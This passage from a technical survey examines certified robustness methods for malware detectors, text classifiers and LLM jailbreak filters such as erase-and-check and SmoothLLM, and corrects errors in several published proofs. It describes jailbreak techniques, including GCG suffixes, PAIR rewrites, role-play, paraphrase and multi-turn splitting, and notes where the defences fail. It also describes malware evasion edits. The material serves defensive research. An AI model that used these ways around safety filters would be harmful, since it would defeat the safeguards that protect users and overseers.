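Chunk voting takes little computation because each byte goes through the network only once, apart from the padding. On an ordinary processor, MalConv took 0.013 seconds per file without voting and 0.054 seconds with 512-byte chunks. AvastConv slowed down more, from 0.054 to 0.67 seconds with 1,024-byte chunks. Computing the certificate then only requires counting the votes, while RS-Del has to classify thousands more copies of the file.

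In a benchmark by Ponte and colleagues, chunk voting generally ranks above random masking and deletion, largely because it is faster. They compare four ways of cutting files into chunks. Two make each chunk a fixed share of the file, such as 10%, with one taking chunks in order and the other from random places.

Proportional chunks solve the problem of short files, since a small program gets as many votes as a large one. But their boundaries depend on the length of the file. With ten chunks, appending ten bytes makes each chunk one byte longer, so every chunk changes and all but the first start at a different position. The bound for appended blocks no longer applies, even though appending is the one kind of insertion that fixed chunks handle without parsing.

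## Text classifiers under word and character edits

RS-Del's proof holds for any sequence of discrete elements, including words. But a 40-word news item has far fewer elements to delete than a 250,000-byte program, and a single word can affect the correct label far more than a single byte can.

### Deleting words

In *CERT-ED*, Huang and colleagues applied random deletion to text by splitting each text at the spaces, deleting words at random and joining the rest. The base classifier is a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on texts with deleted words. The certificate combines RS-Del's fixed-rate proof with the margin condition for several classes. Inserting, deleting or replacing one word counts as one edit, whatever the word's length.

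The experiments use five datasets. AG News (topics) and IMDB (positive and negative film reviews) are standard, but few people have a reason to attack such classifiers, so the experiments also cover spam detection (SpamAssassin), unreliable news (LUN) and satirical news (SatNews). Each cell of the table gives the clean accuracy and the median certified radius in words.

| Collection | Average words | Unprotected accuracy | 80% deleted | 90% deleted | 95% deleted | 99% deleted |
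|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 38 | 94.8% | 93.3%, 2 | 91.7%, 3 | 87.8%, 3 | 25.1%, 0 |
| IMDB | 231 | 93.5% | 89.6%, 1 | 88.3%, 2 | 85.6%, 3 | 68.0%, 6 |
| SpamAssassin | 228 | 98.0% | 97.8%, 3 | 97.8%, 6 | 97.8%, 10 | 84.2%, 25 |
| LUN | 270 | 99.2% | 98.9%, 3 | 98.3%, 6 | 96.1%, 10 | 86.9%, 19 |
| SatNews | 385 | 94.2% | 95.6%, 2 | 93.2%, 5 | 92.1%, 8 | 85.8%, 16 |
| Highest possible radius | | | 3 | 6 | 13 | 68 |

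Classifiers for spam and unreliable news tolerate heavy deletion because many words in these texts indicate the correct label. Film reviews have about as many words as the emails but much smaller certified radii, probably because fewer of their words show whether the review is positive or negative. The AG News classifier fails completely at 99% deletion because, with 38 words per item, about two thirds of the copies have no words left.

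### The lead over masking

Huang and colleagues report that CERT-ED, which deletes words, beats RanMASK, which masks them, on four of the five collections in accuracy and in the number of texts that each certificate covers. In their main comparison, the median radii are equal on four collections, and on SatNews CERT-ED's is 8 words and RanMASK's is 7. The accuracies differ by at most two percentage points. CERT-ED's advantage is that its radius also covers inserted and deleted words.

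RanMASK does better than CERT-ED on AG News, perhaps because text length and word positions matter more when only a few words are visible. But it can fail on longer texts, such as those in IMDB. With 95% of the words masked, its accuracy on IMDB falls to 50%, no better than guessing, while CERT-ED still reaches 85.6%.

Text-CRS, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2024, also addresses inserted and deleted words, but it measures these edits by how far words move. Deleting the first word of a ten-word text moves the other nine words by one place each and a blank by nine places, 18 in total. Text-CRS can certify a total movement of at most 10 for this text, so it cannot certify this deletion. Huang and colleagues prove that its certificates cover no insertions or deletions in texts of more than two words.

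### Attacks on CERT-ED

Huang and colleagues also ran five published attacks on up to 1,000 texts from each collection. CLARE and BAE-I insert and replace words, BERT-Attack and TextFooler only replace words, and DeepWordBug alters characters within words. They ran each attack directly against the smoothed classifiers, and also tested those classifiers on texts that had already fooled the unprotected model. They report that CERT-ED was more robust than RanMASK in 38 of the 50 resulting settings. Their tables show 37, because CERT-ED was more robust in 19 of the 25 settings with direct attacks, not 20.

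The TextFooler attack reduced accuracy on AG News to 22.1% for the unprotected model, 48.5% for RanMASK and 56.1% for CERT-ED.

CERT-ED lost six direct comparisons, all under CLARE or BAE-I, the attacks that insert words. This is surprising, since CERT-ED's certificate covers insertions and RanMASK's does not. The time limit probably explains part of this. Each attack had ten minutes per text and counted as failed if it ran out of time. CERT-ED processes queries about three times as fast as RanMASK, so on AG News CLARE could make an average of 8,891 queries against CERT-ED but only 4,253 against RanMASK. The limit also distorts the SatNews results, where every CLARE attack ran out of time, so CERT-ED's win there reflects only its higher clean accuracy.

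### Counting the texts that a certificate covers

A radius of 6 words isn't directly comparable between the two methods, because RanMASK counts only replacements. The same radius also covers more texts when the input is longer, because there are more places to make the edits. Huang and colleagues therefore count the distinct texts within the certified radius. They call this number the certified cardinality and usually report its base-10 logarithm.

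The count requires a fixed vocabulary, and they use RoBERTa's 50,265 tokens. A text of 20 different words has about 2.1 million neighbours within one edit: roughly one million by replacement, one million by insertion and 20 by deletion. A text of 500 words has about 50 million. For replacements alone, the exact count has a simple formula. For all three kinds of edit, they use the count for a text of the same length that repeats a single word. Such texts have the fewest distinct neighbours, so this count is a lower bound, and it is too low by about a factor of ten.

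By this measure, CERT-ED's certificates on SatNews cover up to 10¹⁰ times as many texts as RanMASK's at the same certified accuracy.

The number of texts a certificate covers depends on the size of the assumed vocabulary. If the vocabulary were ten times larger, a certificate for six edits would cover about a million times as many texts, though the classifier would be no more robust. Nearly all of these texts are nonsense, because they contain words drawn from anywhere in the vocabulary.

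### One deletion rate for every length

At 90% deletion, CERT-ED can certify at most six edits, whatever the text's length. A 20-word sentence keeps two words on average at this rate, and 12% of its copies are empty. The base classifier has to give every empty copy the same label, so in a two-class task one class gets none of those votes, and a 20-word sentence assigned to that class has a certified radius of at most 4. A 500-word article keeps 50 words on average. It could probably lose many more and still be classified correctly, but its certified radius at this deletion rate cannot exceed 6.

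*AdaptDel*, which Huang and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, makes the deletion rate depend on the length of the text. For a text of *n* words, the rate is

ψ(*n*) = max(ψ₀, 1 − *k*/*n*),

where ψ₀ is the lowest rate allowed and *k* is the number of words that a long text keeps on average. For SpamAssassin they set ψ₀ to 90% and *k* to 23, about a tenth of the average length. Emails of up to 230 words lose 90% of their words, as before. An email of 500 words loses 95.4%, which raises the highest possible radius from 6 to 14, and one of 1,000 words loses 97.7%, which raises it to 29.

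A second version, AdaptDel+, groups texts by length and searches for the best *k* for each group. The best *k* gives the largest radius at which certified accuracy on training texts stays above a chosen minimum, which was 40% for Yelp reviews and 75% for the other collections. The base model is trained on texts with 70% to 99% of their words deleted, because the final deletion rates are not yet known.

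### When an edit changes the rate

The fixed-rate proof no longer works if the deletion rate depends on text length, because inserting a word then changes the rate as well as the text. The proof pairs deletion patterns that reduce the original and edited texts to the same copy. At a fixed rate of 90%, one inserted word multiplies the votes for the winning class in these pairs by 0.9, whichever copies they come from.

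Now suppose that a text of 100 words keeps ten on average, so its rate is 90%. After one insertion it has 101 words and the rate is about 90.1%. Longer copies become a little rarer and shorter ones a little more common:

| Words left in the copy | Likelihood after the insertion, relative to before |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.006 |
| 10 | 0.900 |
| 20 | 0.806 |

The loss now depends on which copies supplied the winning votes, so Huang and colleagues assume the worst case, in which those votes came from the copies that lose the most. As in the old proof, they first calculate the smallest share of winning votes that the paired patterns must contain. If the attacker lengthens the text, they fill this share with the longest copies first, since these lose the most. If the attacker shortens it, Huang and colleagues start with the shortest copies.

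This is a form of the knapsack problem, where the goal is to choose items from a limited supply to reach a required total weight with the lowest total value. Each deletion pattern is an item whose weight is its probability in the original text and whose value is its probability in the attacked text. Choosing the items with the lowest ratio of value to weight first gives a valid lower bound on the new vote share.

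In the example, if 98% of the original copies get the winning label, the new bound guarantees about 88.2% after the insertion, almost the same as with a fixed rate of 90%. The correction is small because the insertion barely changes the rate. It can be larger in AdaptDel+, where a single insertion can move a text into the next length group and change its rate abruptly.

The radius no longer has a simple formula, so the certifier tries every combination of insertions, deletions and replacements that adds up to one edit, then two, and so on until the bound fails. It doesn't have to examine individual texts, because the bound depends only on the lengths and on how many of the original words survive. This search takes less than 5% of the running time. The rate could in principle also depend on the content of the text, but the certifier would then have to check every neighbour separately.

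The printed algorithm returns the first radius that fails, the same error as in RanMASK. The accompanying description gives the correct rule, and the published radii are consistent with it. For example, at a minimum rate of 50%, the mean radius on IMDB is 0.34 words, while the printed algorithm would give every correctly classified review a radius of at least 1 word.

### What thirty orders of magnitude amount to

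The next table compares the methods, with CERT-ED and AdaptDel set to 90%. Misclassified texts count as having a radius of zero. The published table mislabels the IMDB and SpamAssassin results, which appear here under their correct names.

| Collection | Method | Clean accuracy | Mean radius, in words | Median log-cardinality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | CERT-ED | 58.6% | 0.75 | none |
| Yelp | AdaptDel | 57.0% | 0.99 | none |
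| Yelp | AdaptDel+ | 56.2% | 0.77 | none |
| IMDB | CERT-ED | 88.3% | 2.35 | 14.5 |
| IMDB | AdaptDel | 88.0% | 2.86 | 14.8 |
| IMDB | AdaptDel+ | 88.1% | 2.77 | 14.0 |
| SpamAssassin | CERT-ED | 97.8% | 5.03 | 38.7 |
| SpamAssassin | AdaptDel | 97.7% | 6.25 | 38.8 |
| SpamAssassin | AdaptDel+ | 96.9% | 12.35 | 72.7 |
| LUN | CERT-ED | 98.2% | 4.94 | 37.7 |
| LUN | AdaptDel | 97.9% | 5.65 | 38.9 |
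| LUN | AdaptDel+ | 95.1% | 10.69 | 66.9 |

Huang and colleagues report a gain of up to 30 orders of magnitude in the median cardinality of the certified region, achieved by AdaptDel+ on SpamAssassin and LUN. For texts of this length, each additional certified edit multiplies the number of texts in the region by a few million, or six to seven orders of magnitude, so 30 orders correspond to about five more words. This is a real improvement on a limit of six, but it does not make an attack 10³⁰ times harder, because an attacker needs only one text outside the region that fools the classifier.

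The comparison also depends on the deletion rate chosen for CERT-ED. At 95% deletion, its median log-cardinality is 67.0 on SpamAssassin and 61.4 on LUN, so AdaptDel+ leads by less than six orders of magnitude, or under one word. At that rate, CERT-ED is also about one percentage point more accurate than AdaptDel+ on both collections. Most of AdaptDel+'s reported gain therefore comes from deleting more words, which a fixed rate can also do.

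AdaptDel treats texts of average length or less exactly as CERT-ED does, so only longer texts can gain from its variable rate. The mean radius reflects these gains better than the median does. At 90%, the mean rises by 14% to 32%, while accuracy falls by at most 1.6 percentage points.

Larger certificates did not noticeably improve the classifier's accuracy under known attacks. On 200 IMDB reviews, accuracy under the TextFooler attack was 48.5% for AdaptDel and 53.0% for CERT-ED, a difference within the margin of error.

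### Bounding the score instead of voting

All these certificates need thousands of copies of each text and have a small chance of being false. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, avoid both problems with LipsLev, a method that calculates how much a single character edit can change the classifier's score. If the winning class leads by more than a given number of edits can remove, that many edits can't change the predicted class.

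Such a limit is called a Lipschitz constant. If *m*(*x*) is the lead of the winning class over another class, the method looks for a number *G* such that

|*m*(*x*) − *m*(*x*′)| ≤ *G* × (Levenshtein distance between *x* and *x*′).

The certified radius is then *m*(*x*)/*G*, rounded down, for the class where this is smallest.

The network has to be simple enough for *G* to be calculated layer by layer. It converts each character into a list of 150 numbers, runs 100 filters over windows of five or ten characters, sets negative responses to zero, adds up each filter's responses over the whole text, and computes a score for each class from these sums. *G* is the product of three quantities:

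- the largest change that one edit can make to the list of numbers for a character
- the combined strength of the filters, added up over the positions in the window
- the largest difference between the output weights of the two classes

For example, suppose replacing a character changes its numbers by at most 1, and the filters are three characters wide, with strengths of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 at the three positions. The replaced character appears once at each position as the filters slide over the text, so the summed responses change by at most 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1. If the output weights differ by 2, the lead changes by at most 2 per edit, so a lead of 5 survives two edits.

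Ordinary training gives a network a *G* far too large to be useful. On SST2, the collection of short sentences labelled by sentiment, networks trained this way reached 86% to 89% accuracy, but none of the sentences received a certificate. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore divide each layer's output by that layer's constant during training, which keeps *G* at 1 or below.

The table gives their results with the vector norm that certified the most texts at distance 2. For a single edit, they could also find the exact share of robust texts by checking every neighbour, at most about 86,000 for an AG News item.

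| Collection | Clean accuracy | Robust to 1 edit, by checking every neighbour | Certified for 1 edit | Certified for 2 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 74.8% | 62.1% | 38.8% | 13.9% |
| SST2 | 69.7% | 45.2% | 18.7% | 1.8% |
| Fake-News | 98.0% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 75.3% |
| IMDB | 69.6% | 61.0% | 28.7% | 6.8% |

The Fake-News figures come from only 50 articles, because checking every neighbour took over 15 minutes per article. On 1,000 articles, LipsLev certified 88.9% for one edit, 76.0% for two and 4.3% for ten.

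LipsLev takes 0.001 to 0.02 seconds per text. Abad Rocamora and colleagues call this four to seven orders of magnitude faster than checking every neighbour, but their timings show a factor of about 900 to 138,000, or three to five orders. However, the LipsLev network is 20 percentage points less accurate on AG News than an unprotected RoBERTa model, which classifies 94.8% of items correctly. Adding layers to the network made it worse.

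### Inserted characters and the LipsLev bound

The calculation above is sound for replaced characters, but the published bound can fail for inserted and deleted ones. An insertion separates characters that were adjacent in a filter's window, so a window near the insertion can change at many positions.

The formula's bound can fail when a letter is inserted. In one example, a long text alternates between two letters with the values +½ and −½, and a single filter 12 characters wide has weights that alternate between +1 and −1. The formula limits the change in the summed response to 12 per edit, but inserting one letter in the middle lowers the response by 15. If each letter is represented by a vector instead of a single number, one insertion can also cause a change of 15 at a width of ten, where the bound is 10. Abad Rocamora and colleagues used that width for three of their four datasets.

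The error is that the proof uses the best alignment of the two texts' filter responses separately for each position in the filter. A valid bound needs a single alignment that works for all positions.

Adding up the changes in every affected window gives a safe bound instead. For a filter of ten characters with equal weights, this bound is 3.5 times as large as the published bound. An article would need a published radius of at least 4 to guarantee that inserting one character doesn't change its classification. On Fake-News, 38.5% of articles reach that radius, compared with 88.9% that reach a radius of 1.

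The published certificates may still be right for most texts. In every setting, checking every one-edit neighbour found at least as many robust texts as LipsLev had certified. But these totals don't show that each certificate was correct, and no such check exists for two edits.

### Words, characters and cost

| | CERT-ED | AdaptDel and AdaptDel+ | LipsLev |
|---|---|---|---|
| One edit changes | a word | a word | a character |
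| Typical radius | median of 1–10 at 80–95% deletion | mean of 0.8–12 | 1 for 19–91% of texts, 2 for 2–75% |
| Time per text | 2.4–5.8 seconds | 1.8–4.1 seconds | 0.001–0.02 seconds |
| Base classifier | any | any | convolutional network with summed responses |
| Chance of a false certificate | 5% | 5% | none for replacements, unproven for insertions and deletions |

Word and character radii are not directly comparable, but a word radius can be converted to a character radius. Changing a character within a word counts as one word edit, and inserting a space into a word counts as two, because it replaces the word with a shorter one and adds another. No single character edit counts as more than two word edits, so a radius of two words covers any change to one character. On AG News, CERT-ED reaches that radius for about half of the items and classifies 93.3% correctly. LipsLev certifies 38.8%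 of the items for one character, with a clean accuracy of 74.8%.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues also compared LipsLev with RS-Del and found the opposite on AG News, where RS-Del with random character deletion certified less than 5% of the items as robust to one edit. But they applied RS-Del to the networks they had trained for LipsLev, which had not been trained on texts with missing characters, so the comparison gives little evidence of what RS-Del can do. Even so, RS-Del certified about 22% of SST2 sentences, compared with at most 19% for LipsLev.

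LipsLev is still useful where speed matters more than accuracy. Extending it to modern language models would be difficult because Transformers have no finite Lipschitz constant in general. These models also group characters into tokens before processing them, and changing one character can change the grouping.

Another way to save time is to keep the vote but use fewer copies. Zargarbashi and colleagues' test does this with CERT-ED's bounds. They mix up insertions and deletions, but this does not affect the test's guarantee for arbitrary edits.

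### Neighbours that deserve another label

Changing one word, such as "likes" to "hates", can reverse the meaning of a sentence. If a certificate covers both versions, the classifier must give them the same label, so it is wrong on one of them. Changing one character can have the same effect, as when "It is now safe" becomes "It is not safe".

How often this happens depends on the task. Huang and colleagues note in *CERT-ED* that a text's sentiment can depend on a single adjective, while signs of fake news are usually spread over the whole article. The classification of a longer text is also less likely to depend on one word or character. Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that SST2 sentences robust to any single character edit averaged 110 characters, while the others averaged 93.

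A spam detector's certificate protects harmless verdicts as well as spam verdicts, which can help an attacker. If a harmless email has a certified radius of 10 words, someone can add a ten-word request for the reader's password and the detector must still classify it as harmless. Protecting spam verdicts is more reasonable, because an email can lose ten words and still be recognisable as spam. RS-Del's unequal vote thresholds would reduce the problem by shifting protection to the spam class, but CERT-ED gives all classes the same threshold.

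One response is to certify only edits that preserve the meaning, as Robin Jia and colleagues did in 2019 in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*. The attacker may replace each word only with one from a list of its synonyms. As Abad Rocamora and colleagues explain, the method represents a word and its synonyms by a range for each of the numbers that encode them, then calculates the range of possible outputs of each layer. For instance, if a layer computes 2*a* − *b*, with *a* between 1 and 3 and *b* between 0 and 2, its output lies between 0 and 6. No allowed substitution can change the classification if the lowest possible score of the winning class is above the highest possible score of every other class.

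This covers an attacker who replaces every word at once, which none of the edit certificates can do. The method works only because the synonym lists are short. If any word could replace any other, the ranges would include every possible text of the same length, and no verdict could be certified. SAFER (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) also uses synonym lists, but it takes a vote over copies of the text with randomly chosen synonyms, so it works with any classifier.

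A certificate based on synonym lists doesn't cover misspellings, inserted words, or synonyms missing from the lists. Whether two words are interchangeable can also depend on the sentence. In a review, "cheap" may mean "inexpensive" or "shoddy", so a list that contains both lets an attacker turn praise into criticism.

With edit distance, the defender doesn't need to predict which words the attacker will use. But edit distance is a poor measure of meaning, since a small edit can change what a text says and a faithful paraphrase can be many edits away. Language models can rewrite a whole message while keeping its content, and such a rewrite usually changes far more than the 10 or 12 words that the best of these certificates cover.

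## Filters that erase tokens from a prompt and check the rest

A request for something dangerous stays just as harmful when someone adds a string of nonsense to it, whereas adding a word to a film review can change the review's meaning. A filter that screens prompts for a chatbot should therefore give the same verdict with or without the string. But such strings can work as jailbreaks, which get a harmful request past a filter or past the model's training to refuse it. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) proposed erase-and-check, a defence that guarantees that adding a limited number of tokens cannot hide a request the filter recognises as harmful.

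### One erased version is the original request

The procedure runs an ordinary filter on the prompt it receives and on versions of that prompt with up to *d* tokens erased. If the filter flags any of them as harmful, the procedure flags the prompt. In this example the attacker has added two tokens at the end:

```
received prompt:     how do I pick a lock xx yy
1 token erased:      how do I pick a lock xx
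2 tokens erased:     how do I pick a lock
3 tokens erased:     how do I pick a
```

The proof takes three lines:

1. Suppose the filter flags a request *P*, and an attacker adds at most *d* tokens to it.
2. The procedure checks every way of erasing up to *d* tokens, so one of the versions it checks is *P*.
3. The filter flags that version, so the procedure flags the attacker's prompt.

The argument doesn't rely on sampling, so a certificate cannot be false if the filter is deterministic. If the filter's answers are partly random, as a language model's can be, the procedure is guaranteed to be at least as likely to flag the altered prompt as the filter is to flag the original.

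The guarantee covers only harmful prompts. It does not rule out an attack that makes a harmless prompt look harmful. Kumar and colleagues see little reason for users to do this to their own prompts. But when an assistant reads web pages or emails, outsiders write part of its input and could get a harmless request refused.

The certificate is also limited by how well the filter detects unaltered harmful requests. The filter's detection rate on these requests is the certified detection rate for every *d*.

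Erase-and-check flags a prompt if even one version is flagged, which is the extreme case of RS-Del's low vote thresholds. Kumar and colleagues compared it with a majority vote over the same versions. With *d* = 20 there are 21 versions, and if the added suffix has 11 tokens, 11 versions still contain part of it, which is a majority. The vote can therefore certify at most 10 added tokens, while erase-and-check certifies 20.

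Checking more versions of a prompt causes more false alarms. If a filter wrongly flagged one version in 1,000, independently each time, it would reject 2% of harmless prompts that have 21 versions and 84% of those that have 1,811.

### Counting the checks

Kumar and colleagues distinguish three modes of attack: a suffix at the end, a block inserted anywhere, and single tokens scattered through the prompt. The number of versions to check depends heavily on the mode. These are the counts for a received prompt of 100 tokens, including any that the attacker added:

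| What the attacker may add | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| A suffix of up to 20 tokens | 21 |
| One block of up to 20 tokens, anywhere | 1,811 |
| Two blocks of up to 20 tokens each | about 1.3 million |
| Up to 3 scattered tokens | 166,751 |
| Up to 6 scattered tokens | about 1.27 billion |

Covering two blocks of added tokens, up to 40 tokens in total, takes more checks than covering three scattered tokens.

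Covering suffixes takes so few checks that the number of erased tokens hardly needs a limit. A filter can check every possible beginning of a 100-token prompt in 100 checks, which covers a suffix of any length, as long as the filter does not raise too many false alarms on unfinished sentences.

The guarantee has a small gap because appended text can merge with the last token of the request. If a request ends in "cat" and the attacker appends "alogue", the tokenizer may treat "catalogue" as one token. Erasing that token also removes "cat", so none of the shortened versions matches the original request. Erasing characters instead of tokens would close the gap but require more checks.

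### Results with two filters from 2023

Kumar and colleagues built one filter by instructing Llama 2, a language model from Meta, to label prompts as harmful or not. They built the other by training DistilBERT, a much smaller model, on 400 harmful and 400 harmless prompts. The harmful prompts came from AdvBench, a collection of 520 short, blunt requests, and ChatGPT wrote the harmless ones. The training data also included fragments of the harmless prompts, labelled harmless, so that the filter would not label a prompt harmful just because words were missing.

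The Llama 2 filter detected 92% of the AdvBench requests, and DistilBERT detected all 120 in its test set. These are the certified detection rates in all three modes. DistilBERT's perfect score on 120 requests is still compatible with a true rate of about 97.5%.

With suffixes of up to 20 tokens erased, the Llama 2 version passed 97% of the harmless prompts and the DistilBERT version 98%. Llama 2 got worse faster when the procedure erased blocks, and Kumar and colleagues stopped at 12 tokens. DistilBERT was up to 40 times faster, which allowed larger budgets:

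| What the DistilBERT version erases | Harmless prompts passed | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| One block of up to 10 tokens | 98.3% | 0.28 |
| One block of up to 30 tokens | 98.3% | 0.30 |
| Up to 2 scattered tokens | 100% | 0.32 |
| Up to 4 scattered tokens | 100% | 4.59 |
| Up to 6 scattered tokens | 99.2% | 28.11 |

The first two rows are nearly identical because the harmless prompts average only 14 tokens, so a larger budget allows little extra erasing. Short prompts also make the last row look better than longer prompts would. A 14-token prompt has 6,476 versions with up to six tokens erased, while a 100-token prompt has 1.27 billion.

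The false-alarm rates were measured on clearly harmless prompts, such as requests to describe Marie Curie's life or explain solar energy. The experiments included no borderline prompts, such as a question about the safe dose of a medicine, which would be a harder test. Newer filters may miss fewer harmful prompts and raise fewer false alarms. The proof applies to them unchanged, but their detection and false-alarm rates need to be measured again.

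Kumar and colleagues also tried shortcuts that give up the guarantee. They tested these with a version of GCG, an automated attack that adds a string of tokens to a request, adapted to target the DistilBERT filter. With 20 added tokens, the filter on its own missed every harmful prompt. Checking a random 30% of the erased versions brought detection back above 90%, in less than 0.03 seconds. The original prompt without the added string would be among the checked versions only about 30% of the time, so removing part of the string must usually have been enough to defeat the attack. However, the attack targeted only the filter, and one designed for the shortcut might do better.

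### SmoothLLM and its fragile strings

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) is a defence that relies on the same fragility. It makes several copies of a prompt, typically no more than 20, and randomly changes a small percentage of the characters in each. The language model answers every copy, and a separate judge classifies each answer as harmful or harmless. SmoothLLM returns an answer that matches the majority classification.

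Its guarantee rests on an assumption about the attack string, which Robey and colleagues call *k*-unstable: the attack fails exactly when at least *k* characters of the string have changed. Let α be the chance that a random copy has that many changes. The defence works if at least half of the *N* copies resist the attack, so its chance of success is

the sum of C(*N*, *t*) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ over all *t* from *N*/2 (rounded up) to *N*.

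With ten copies, this is 99.4% when α = 0.8 but only 37% when α = 0.4, and adding many more copies would lower the latter figure.

The printed formula for α contains a counting error. If the attack string is the last two characters of a four-character prompt, one random change hits it with probability 1/2, but the formula gives 1/4. At the usual settings, the formula understates the protection because of this error.

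A bigger problem is that SmoothLLM's proof, unlike those for RS-Del and erase-and-check, holds only for strings that are fragile in the way it assumes. A defender cannot tell whether a prompt contains such a string, and an attacker can look for one that survives more changes, so the proof does not provide a certificate in the sense used for the other methods.

### Whether attack strings are that fragile

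In Robey and colleagues' experiments, the GCG attack succeeded on 98% of prompts for Vicuna and 51% for Llama 2, two open models, when no defence was used. SmoothLLM reduced both rates to below 1% when it replaced random characters and voted over more than six copies of the prompt. Attacks that the researchers optimised against a stand-in for SmoothLLM did no better than ordinary ones.

Their test with only two copies shows that the assumption does not hold exactly. In that test, an attack succeeds only if both copies still produce a harmful answer. With 10% of the characters changed, this happened for 14% to 40% of Vicuna's prompts, depending on the kind of change, so the attack must still have worked on at least that share of individual copies. Some of these successes may be errors by the judge, which looked for standard refusal phrases. Robey and colleagues found that such judges can count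 a reply saying the question makes no sense as a successful attack.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption directly on versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna with seven billion parameters. They changed more and more characters of the attack strings and found that success fell gradually and then levelled off. For GCG on Llama 2 with *k* random replacements, they fitted the curve

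success rate = 0.292 *e*^(−0.376*k*) + 0.013.

This gives 4.4% after six changes and never falls below 1.3%. For changes to a contiguous stretch of characters, the floor was 4.3%.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra therefore propose a weaker assumption, that the attack succeeds with probability at most ε once at least *k* characters of the attack string have changed. In their worked example, SmoothLLM changes 24 characters in each copy of a 240-character prompt that ends in a 100-character attack string. At least six of the changes fall in the attack string about 98% of the time. With ε = 5%, each copy resists the attack with probability at least 93%. They recommend ten copies to give the defense a 95% chance of success, though by their formula two would be enough.

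But the fitted curve is an average over many strings, while the formula requires the value of ε for a particular string. An average of 5% could mean that every string survives in 5% of its copies, in which case voting stops nearly all of them, or that 5% of the strings survive in every copy, in which case voting stops none of that 5%. The result is useful for forecasting a known attack on a known model, but it does not cover attacks that nobody has measured.

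SmoothLLM is also less effective against PAIR, an attack in which a second language model rewrites the request in fluent language. It cut PAIR's success rate from 82% to 47% on Vicuna and from 50% to 25% on GPT-4, while in the same comparison it cut GCG's from 58% to 1% on Vicuna. Changing characters also makes models less accurate on ordinary tasks. With 20 copies of each prompt and 5% of the characters changed in one contiguous stretch, Llama 2's accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, dropped from 76.7% to 70.3%.

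### Later certificates for prompts

Some later work replaces SmoothLLM's assumption with bounds that hold for any language model. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) finds the worst model consistent with the observed average by solving a knapsack problem, as AdaptDel does for texts of varying length. It bounds only the chance that the model outputs the word "sure", which often begins a compliant answer.

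*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead hides random tokens in each of many copies of the user's message and takes a vote across the copies. It reports an average certified radius of about 15 tokens when each copy keeps 70% of the message. But the valid radius is zero, because any changed token stays visible in most copies. The same is true of RanMASK with 40% of the words masked.

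The theorem wrongly states that the winner's lead must exceed 1 − 2ρ, where ρ is the share of copies that hide all the changed tokens. The proof shows that the lead must exceed 2 − 2ρ. With the 100,000 copies used, even the incorrect condition allows at most seven changed tokens, so the published radii do not follow from it either. If each copy keeps only 10% of the message, the valid limit is six tokens, compared with a reported median of 28. Accuracy on a general knowledge test also falls to 34% at that setting. The tests against actual attacks do not depend on the theorem. In them, keeping 70% of the tokens cut GCG's success rate from 84.2% to 1.2%.

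Two papers from May 2026 also extend smoothing. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) certifies a safety filter for text-and-image prompts against simultaneous changes to both the text and the image. For suffix attacks, it randomises only the appended tokens, which keeps the request readable but limits the text guarantee to those tokens. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) gives a general analysis of defences like SmoothLLM and adds a repair step after the random changes to preserve more of the model's helpfulness.

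*Adversarial Suffix Filtering* (2025) tries to avoid the computation erase-and-check requires by removing suspicious suffixes before the prompt reaches the model. It describes that computation as exponential, which is true when the adversarial tokens can be scattered through the prompt. For suffixes, the number of checks grows only linearly with the maximum number of tokens erased.

### Requests that neither method covers

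Erase-and-check can remove tokens that an attacker added, but if the attacker changes even one word of the request itself, no erased version equals the original. The proof would extend to *s* replaced tokens if the filter also flagged the original request with any *s* of its tokens missing, because erasing the replacements produces such a version. Kumar and colleagues did not measure whether the filter does this, and they leave changes to the request itself to future work. *CluCERT*, by Wang, Jin and colleagues, addresses synonym substitution with a separate smoothing method.

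A paraphrase can change every word, and a role-play scenario can make the harmful request part of a fluent story. Such prompts contain no separate string for erase-and-check to erase and nothing fragile for SmoothLLM to disrupt. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested both defences with 100 fluent jailbreak prompts on six open models. On average, 13.3% of the attacks succeeded without a defence, 15.2% with SmoothLLM and 13.2% with erase-and-check. The erase-and-check figure was the same with erasure limits of 10%, 30% and 50% of the prompt.

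These averages depend almost entirely on two models, because the other four refused all 100 prompts without any defence. With erase-and-check, attack success on one model rose from 0% to 11%, although a filter that only blocks prompts cannot increase it except through chance variation in the model's answers. Pratap and colleagues also count some jailbreaks as missed when every erased version was unsafe, but erase-and-check as Kumar and colleagues define it would have blocked them. The audit is therefore better evidence about SmoothLLM than about erase-and-check, even though the proof for erase-and-check clearly does not cover such prompts.

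Neither guarantee helps when an attacker spreads a harmful goal over several messages that each look harmless. The Llama 2 filter also missed 8% of AdvBench's openly harmful requests when they were unaltered.

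## Published evasion attacks set against the certified budgets

Most published attacks on malware detectors change far more bytes than RS-Del can certify. Huang and colleagues ran five of them on 500 malicious programs from Sleipnir2 and measured the Levenshtein distance between each program and its altered version. The table lists the median distances and RS-Del's median certified radii on Sleipnir2 in order of size.

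| Size | Attack with this median change | RS-Del setting with this median radius |
|---|---|---|
| 17 bytes | changes header fields that the program does not need | |
| 22 bytes | | 97% of bytes deleted |
| 58 bytes | changes the unused part of the DOS header | |
| 68 bytes | | 99% deleted |
| 137 bytes | | 99.5% deleted |
| 578 bytes | | 99.5% deleted, 5% vote threshold, malicious files only |
| 688 bytes | | 99.9% deleted (clean accuracy 83.7%) |
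| 17.2 KB | moves code to a new section | |
| 34.7 KB | fills unused space between or after the sections | |
| 2.10 MB | adds sections from harmless programs (GAMMA) | |

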